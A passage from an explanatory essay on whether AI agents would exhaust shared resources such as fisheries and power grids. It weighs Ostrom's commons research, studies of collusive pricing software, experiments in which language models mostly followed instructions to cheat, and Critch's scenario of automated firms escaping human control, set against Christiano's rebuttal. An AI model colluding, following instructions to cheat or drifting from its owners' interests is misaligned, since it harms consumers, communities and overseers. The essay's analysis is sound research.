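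This pattern is hard to explain if the software merely helped each station understand its own customers, since a station without competitors should then have gained too. But a station can change its habits without buying software, and if a brand introduced a new pricing policy together with the software, the policy's effect could be mistaken for the software's. The researchers also couldn't see whether competing stations used the same supplier. If they did, the supplier could have coordinated their prices without any of the programs learning to do so. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence that any of the companies behaved anticompetitively.

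The German study therefore supports the warning about prices but doesn't confirm the mechanism in the simulations. Frick says margins there took a couple of years to rise, much less time than the simulated Q-learners needed. The stations' programs may have learned faster, partly because suppliers first train them on past data. Alternatively, something other than this kind of learning may have raised the margins.

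### Why a fishery is harder to test

Several conditions made the German study possible. Disclosure rules made petrol prices public, and stations changed them often enough for the researchers to detect signs of the software. The software became available at a known time. Most usefully, there were many separate local markets, so the researchers could compare those where every station adopted the software with those where only some or none did.

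Boats that share a fish stock don't allow such a comparison, because a boat without the software fishes the same depleted stock as a boat with it. Satellite tracks might reveal a sudden change in how a boat searches for fish, as prices revealed a change at petrol stations, but many industrial vessels don't appear in public tracking data.

Fish stocks are also much harder to measure than prices. Suppose new software made a stock shrink by 2% a year and yearly surveys were typically off by 10%. Even with a trend line fitted to all the surveys, distinguishing the decline from chance would take about ten years, and natural swings in the stock would make it take longer. By then the damage might be hard to undo, whereas a petrol station can lower its prices overnight.

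Electricity is closer to the German case. Britain has many separate local networks and millions of meters that record use every half-hour. Researchers could therefore compare streets before and after people buy smarter chargers, instead of simulating the overloads as the Strathclyde researchers did. Such a study would be valuable mostly as evidence about congestion.

### Evidence that would carry more weight

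A simulator fitted to a real resource would be a good start if it accurately models the users, and not only the fish or the water. The Amu Darya simulation had real inflow data and still produced opposite outcomes. A simulator of northern cod should first reproduce the collapse of 1992 from the fleet, the quotas and the faulty surveys of the time. If it can't, its forecast for a fleet of AI agents deserves little trust. Hertz and colleagues suggest training simulated users to imitate records of what people actually did, which would help.

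Simulated groups should also be more mixed. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso stopped the learning and paired sellers from different training runs, 80% of the price increase disappeared. Restraint in a commons could disappear in the same way. Fishing agents that learned to take turns in one simulator might overfish alongside agents trained in another. Researchers could test this cheaply by having people and agents from several developers fish the same simulated stock, then comparing these mixed groups with all-human groups under the same rules.

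A staged trial could then move to a real resource with the old limits still in place. A region with many small lakes would suit this, since each lake has its own stock. Managers could choose half of the lakes at random, let software plan the fishing there within the quota, and agree in advance on a stock level at which fishing stops. Such a trial can't show directly what would happen without a quota. But if the managers recorded the catch the software proposed before the quota reduced it, they would learn, without risking the fish, whether the software tends to overfish.

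It takes records of real use to show how often AI agents exhaust a shared resource. Clark and Ershov want competition authorities to take a census of petrol-pricing software, and fisheries and energy regulators could do the same for software that controls extraction. A useful record of an incident would include the agent's instructions, what data it had about the stock, how much it took and whether a person stepped in. Regulators would also have to count the deployments where nothing went wrong, because ten collapses among twenty deployments would be a far higher rate than ten among twenty thousand.

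## Whether AI would do more damage than people do

The fourth premise holds only if AI agents do lasting damage that the people in their place would have avoided. Even a full count of the stocks that agents had exhausted wouldn't settle this, because people exhaust stocks too. Those people might manage a stock as badly as the officials who oversaw the collapse of Canada's northern cod, or as well as a village that has shared one pasture for centuries.

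### How people share a stock

Ostrom described such villages in *Governing the Commons* (1990). In Törbel, in the Swiss Alps, a rule from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed over the winter. Fishers in Alanya, Turkey, drew lots for fishing spots each September and then moved one spot over every day, so everyone got a turn at the good ones. Other communities she studied never agreed on working rules.

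From these comparisons Ostrom drew eight conditions that lasting arrangements tend to meet. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) gives the usual list, which in plain words is:

1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions.
3. The people who live under the rules can help to change them.
4. Those who monitor the resource and its users answer to the users.
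5. Penalties depend on how serious the offence is.
6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. Outside authorities respect the users' right to govern themselves.
8. If the resource belongs to a larger system, governance has several layers.

*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that failed arrangements tend to violate these conditions. This is a pattern among cases, so it can't show how much any one condition contributes. Researchers can test that in laboratory experiments by adding one rule at a time.

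Janssen, Holahan, Ostrom and colleagues (2010) did this with 165 people in 33 groups in *Lab Experiments for the Study of Social-Ecological Systems*. Each group's five players moved figures around a shared screen to collect tokens worth two cents each. As in the orchard, regrowth depended on how many tokens remained. Each four-minute period began with 210 tokens. A group that grabbed everything right away would collect little more than that, but one that kept the screen half full until shortly before the end could collect about 665.

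Groups that started out unable to talk or fine each other collected every token on the screen in about 90 seconds, and did so even faster in the second and third periods. The table gives each rule's estimated effect on the number of tokens a group collected per period, compared with a baseline of about 298.

| Rule | Change in tokens |
|---|---|
| Members can chat before this period | +92 |
| Members can fine each other in this period | +4 |
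| Members could chat in the first three periods | +121 |
| Members could fine each other in the first three periods | −32 |

Current fines had no detectable effect. A fine took one token from the sender and two from the target, but without conversation the target couldn't tell what it was for and didn't harvest more slowly. In groups that could chat, fined players did slow down. These groups often planned to wait a set time before harvesting so that the tokens could multiply.

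The same kind of group can manage a shared resource very badly or fairly well, depending on whether its members can talk to each other. A comparison between people and AI agents therefore means little unless both have the same chance to talk.

The orchard game allows a rough comparison between agents and people when the people can't talk to each other. At their worst, Perolat's agents stripped the orchard about halfway through an episode, while the people stripped it in less than 40% of a period. The groups differed in size and the tokens grew back by a different rule, so this doesn't show that people are worse, but it gives no support to the idea that learning agents are unusually destructive. The agents' beam also helped protect the orchard, which the human players' fines failed to do, probably because the beam removed its target from the game, while the meaning of a fine was unclear.

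### Can AI agents meet Ostrom's conditions?

The first condition, that users know who belongs to the group, is hard to meet online. Willis and colleagues give the example of many assistants that draw on one service but are anonymous to one another and have no way to agree on limits. The condition is easier to meet in a fishery, because a licence belongs to a boat, and inspectors can identify the boat without knowing what software directs it. The same is true of a pump or a grid connection.

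Agents may respond to being watched even more than people do. In public goods games, players choose how much money to pay into a common fund. In *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025), language models contributed about 35% of their money when individual contributions were hidden and about 60% when everyone could see them. In the comparable human experiments, visibility raised contributions by only 6 percentage points. The researchers ran just five simulations of each version, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

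Penalties look less promising. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) compared small, older Qwen models with published data on people. Four players each received 20 tokens a round, and every token put in the common pot returned 0.4 tokens to each of them, so contributing helped the group but left the contributor with less. Letting players fine one another raised people's contributions by about 12 tokens but slightly lowered the models'.

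When players can give both fines and rewards, people and models enforce cooperation differently. People gave 1.66 fines for every reward, according to *Corrupted by Reasoning*, while every model tested gave more rewards than fines. The best models still contributed about as much as people did, averaging 18.7 tokens compared with 18.3.

Models may also set penalties too low. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), free-riders took over the simulated population by the second round when the model chose the penalties. When the researchers fixed the penalty at 6 and the punisher's own loss at 1, a cooperative strategy took over.

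Whether an agent understands deterrence matters less for a real resource, because a regulator can fine the agent's owner. The fine can work if the owner responds by changing the agent's instructions. Owners, rather than agents, also need a say in the rules, because although Rehm's agents could write and pass their own laws, the way the ballot presented a law strongly affected their votes.

How AI compares with people depends on the model. Teo found that people's contributions declined over ten rounds while those of the Qwen models held steady or rose, which makes the Qwen models look like better partners. But Teo also cites a benchmark by Affonso in which cooperation varied 48-fold among 25 models, and models stopped cooperating in the last round of a game with a known end.

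### Where AI could do better

A skipper who promises to limit his catch may change his mind when the nets are full. His promise can be more credible if he delegates the decision to a program that he can't alter midway, because the program will do what he set it to do. Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022) reported in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* that delegating to such programs made people more cooperative.

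In *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025) tested this further with 460 people in groups of four. Each person had 40 coins, and the group had to pay 80 into a common account over ten rounds. If it fell short, its members had a 50% chance of losing everything they had kept. Some people played for themselves, while others programmed an agent in advance and couldn't adjust it during the game.

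People with agents paid something in more rounds than people without agents. When each payment had to be 0, 2 or 4 coins, groups with agents also paid more overall, averaging 92 coins in the first game. But when players could choose any whole number from 0 to 4, 91% of the groups without agents reached the target, and groups with agents did so significantly less often. The agents' payments varied widely and often added up to too much or too little.

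In a fishery, that kind of imprecision could cancel the benefit of commitment. A fleet that sticks to a catch slightly above what the fish can replace will still deplete the stock. Hammond and colleagues list rigid and mistaken commitments among the risks from groups of AI agents.

AI could also help people work out how much they can safely take. In the simulated fisheries described earlier, learning agents beat simple rules mainly when they used information that those rules ignored. But the people who most need this help work in small fisheries that have no stock assessment and often little other information to use.

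Cheap monitoring is the most practical advantage because it directly supports one of Ostrom's conditions. But the camera and satellite tools described earlier work even if no AI agent runs a boat, so they are evidence for using AI in fisheries generally, and little evidence about agents that do the fishing.

### Where AI could do worse

Speed is the most familiar worry. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading programs from many companies wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes, before people stepped in and reversed the damage (Critch and Russell, 2023, *TASRA*). *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) takes the crash as a warning that safeguards for AI agents must be ready beforehand, since nobody can supervise thousands of decisions in an instant.

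Killing a fish is irreversible, but a boat still needs days to reach the fishing grounds and haul its nets, however fast its software runs. Software speed matters more for pumps, batteries and web servers. Willis and colleagues mention crawlers that competed for training data so aggressively that they knocked some small code-hosting sites offline. People downloading pages by hand wouldn't have done that, so the automated users did more harm than human ones would have, although websites can recover.

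Another worry is that many agents may be copies of one model and make the same mistake. Suppose a hundred boats share a lake with 50 tonnes of fish, the stock at which the fish replace themselves fastest, at 10 tonnes a year. (This is the logistic lake with K at 100 tonnes and r at 0.4.) Each boat estimates its share of the safe catch, with a typical error of 20%. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel out, and the fleet's total is typically off by only 2%. If every boat runs the same model on the same data, the total is typically off by 20%.

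When that error is upward, the fleet with one model takes 12 tonnes a year and empties the lake in the fourteenth year. A fleet that overshot by 2% would take about fifty years to empty it, which gives people much longer to notice.

Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* argues that such a failure is hard to spot because the agents all agree, which makes it look as though several independent checks have confirmed the answer. The paper does not measure this, and there seem to be no data on how much the errors of agents that manage resources overlap. The nearest evidence is the suspected rush among identical agents in GovSim.

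People can also share an error, as Canada's cod scientists did, but the inshore fishermen had their own evidence and spoke up. If every boat in a fleet used the same AI model, there would be no such independent check. Owners could avoid this by deliberately using different models or keeping people who could object.

Owners may also have fewer scruples when they delegate to AI. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), people rolled a die in private and earned one cent for each point they reported. About 95% of those who reported their own rolls were honest. When people wrote explicit rules for a machine to follow, about 75% asked for honest reports. When they only had to set a dial somewhere between accuracy and profit, about 15% chose full accuracy.

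The language models were also more likely than people to follow instructions to cheat. About half of the human agents told in writing to cheat as much as possible refused, although they were paid to comply. The models, which ranged from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, overwhelmingly complied. Explicit prohibitions reduced their compliance but usually didn't eliminate it.

A die roll worth six cents is very different from a fishery, but the dial resembles how a company might instruct a fishing agent. An owner can ask for the largest profit without telling anyone to take the last school of fish, and no crew member is there to refuse. The die-roll results are the best evidence that AI could make overuse worse, and they concern the people who give the instructions as much as the agents.

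Some evidence suggests that AI wouldn't do more damage than people do. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, people could secretly let a language model make decisions that affected a partner. They did so about 41% of the time, yet payoffs didn't fall.

Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, argue more broadly that people at least have norms, reputations and laws that give them reasons for restraint, while AI agents have no such "social fabric" yet. They imagine the crews of a hundred fishing boats hearing a warning about whales. Ninety crews turn back, out of sympathy or fear of a fine, and ten carry on and profit. The argument is plausible for anonymous agents online, but a fishing company that buys AI software still has its licence, its neighbours and its legal duties, so the social pressure on it may weaken without disappearing.

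### How large the harm could become

Most of the harm in the experiments would be local in reality. A lake would lose its fish or a server would fail, and the people who relied on it would wait or go elsewhere. A regional collapse like that of northern cod is far worse. People caused the cod collapse, but AI agents could presumably cause another where catch limits are missing or wrong.

Human survival would be at risk only if something people can't replace failed almost everywhere. Losing every wild fishery would be a disaster for many coastal countries, but it wouldn't threaten human survival. The world's wild catch is roughly 11 kilograms per person a year, and most of the world's food comes from land.

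The main argument that automated users of resources could endanger humanity is therefore about whole economies. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, made it in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) through a story about a "production web".

In the story, companies buy software that gives managers advice and soon does their jobs. Companies that automate less fall behind. Automated firms in mining, construction, power and manufacturing begin to trade mostly with each other, until together they can run without anyone else's input. Regulators can't follow what the firms are doing, and people depend too heavily on their cheap goods to shut them down. Eventually the firms use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

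Critch tells several versions of the story. In one, software replaces managers first, and in another it replaces engineers first. In a third, the banks automate too instead of being bypassed. They all end the same way. His main point is that competition drives the process, so fixing or stopping any one company may not prevent it.

Critch and Russell tell a similar story and add possible endings. In the best ending, people shut the web down but suffer decades of economic disruption and possibly famine. The table breaks the argument into steps and shows how relevant the experiments on shared resources are to each.

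| Step | Do commons experiments test it? |
|---|---|
| Companies automate because it benefits them at first | No |
| Companies that keep people in charge lose to faster rivals | Partly, where users copy whoever earns most |
| People can't agree to slow down or stop | Partly, where groups fail to agree on restraint |
| Automated firms no longer need human workers or customers | No |
| The firms' goals drift away from what people want | No |
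| The firms use up what people need to live | No |

The last step differs from the emptied lake in the incentive to conserve. Rivals in the fish war leave some fish in the water because they want to catch fish next season. The firms in Critch's story don't need farmland or oxygen, so they would have no such reason to hold back. We therefore can't infer from the experiments how far such firms would go. The experiments also don't show that such firms could arise.

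Critch and Russell support the earlier steps mostly with analogies. They point to the oil industry, which people created but governments find hard to regulate, and to some ants that feed on acacia trees, lose the ability to digest anything else, and end up protecting the trees. These examples make dependence easier to imagine, but they don't show that a closed loop of automated firms is likely.

### Why would the firms stop serving their owners?

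Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied to Critch in 2021 that the story doesn't explain its central event. He argued that an AI that does what its company's owners want could automate, trade and compete like any other and still hand the proceeds to people. If food or water ran short, it would work hard to secure them, because its owners would want to live. In Christiano's view, the story therefore assumes that the individual AI systems have already stopped doing what their owners want. The root cause would then be an ordinary failure to control each system rather than competition.

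Critch answered that owners would give up control gradually. A board that checks its automated chief executive's decisions every week is slower than a rival that doesn't, so it checks less often. Each board wishes the others would stop cutting back on checks, but none can stop alone without falling behind. The system follows its instructions throughout, but the results drift further from what the board would have chosen. Christiano responded that a system which keeps its owners content while drifting towards their deaths is a central example of what research on controlling AI is meant to prevent.

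They also disagreed about how much a company loses by looking after people. Christiano compared an investor who reinvests 95% of their income with a world that reinvests 99%. He estimated that the investor's share of wealth would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the fraction of income reinvested, the fall is closer to a third. Either way, keeping people alive costs too little for competition to quickly eliminate those who pay for it. Critch accepted that the cost is small in the long run but thought that ruthless companies could gain a decisive lead early on.

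Other critics doubted that governments would stand by. They argued that a few powerful states control most of the world's advanced industry and already regulate companies for much less serious reasons than human extinction. These states' AI advisers, if honest, would also warn them. Critch still put the chance of extinction this century through such a gradual race at 10% or more.

The critics have the stronger argument about depletion. Farmland and reservoirs have owners, and an AI that still served those owners would protect their property. People would have to lose control of AI on a wide scale before it overused these resources, and the two sides disagree mainly about whether competition could cause that loss of control. Overfishing in a simulated lake isn't evidence for either side.

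### Proposals for governing economies of agents

The disagreement matters for policy because controlling each AI system better wouldn't be enough if the problem is competition between their owners. Critch and Russell want regulators to set shared rules for algorithms, much as the US Food and Drug Administration tests food and medicines for harms that no single customer could detect. Hammond and colleagues recommend testing agents in groups before release and settling who is liable when several agents cause harm together. Liability would help most with owners like those in Köbis's experiments, who could otherwise profit from vague instructions without being held responsible for the results.

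*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* applies Ostrom's conditions to AI itself. It discusses how a community could share training data, models or computing power, for example through a trust or a cooperative. Sharing these could give small fisheries a say in the tools they use, but it wouldn't limit what anyone's agent takes from the sea.

Tomašev and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, make the most detailed proposal. They expect agents to trade with one another in an economy of their own, and they ask how easily trouble there could spread to everyone else. They think this economy will arise by accident, with few barriers around it, unless someone intervenes. They suggest building barriers deliberately, for instance by giving agents a separate currency and controlling how it converts into ordinary money. Digital credentials would let agents prove facts about themselves,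 which could help with Ostrom's first condition. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that no company or government can build such barriers alone, and that a completely sealed economy would be useless.

Such a barrier could contain a financial crash better than it could protect a fish stock, since an agent that directs a real boat is already acting outside the agents' economy. Tomašev and colleagues also propose auctions in which agents bid for scarce resources. An auction could divide a river's water among farms efficiently and without a race to pump it first. But before the bidding starts, someone would still have to decide how much water to leave in the river.
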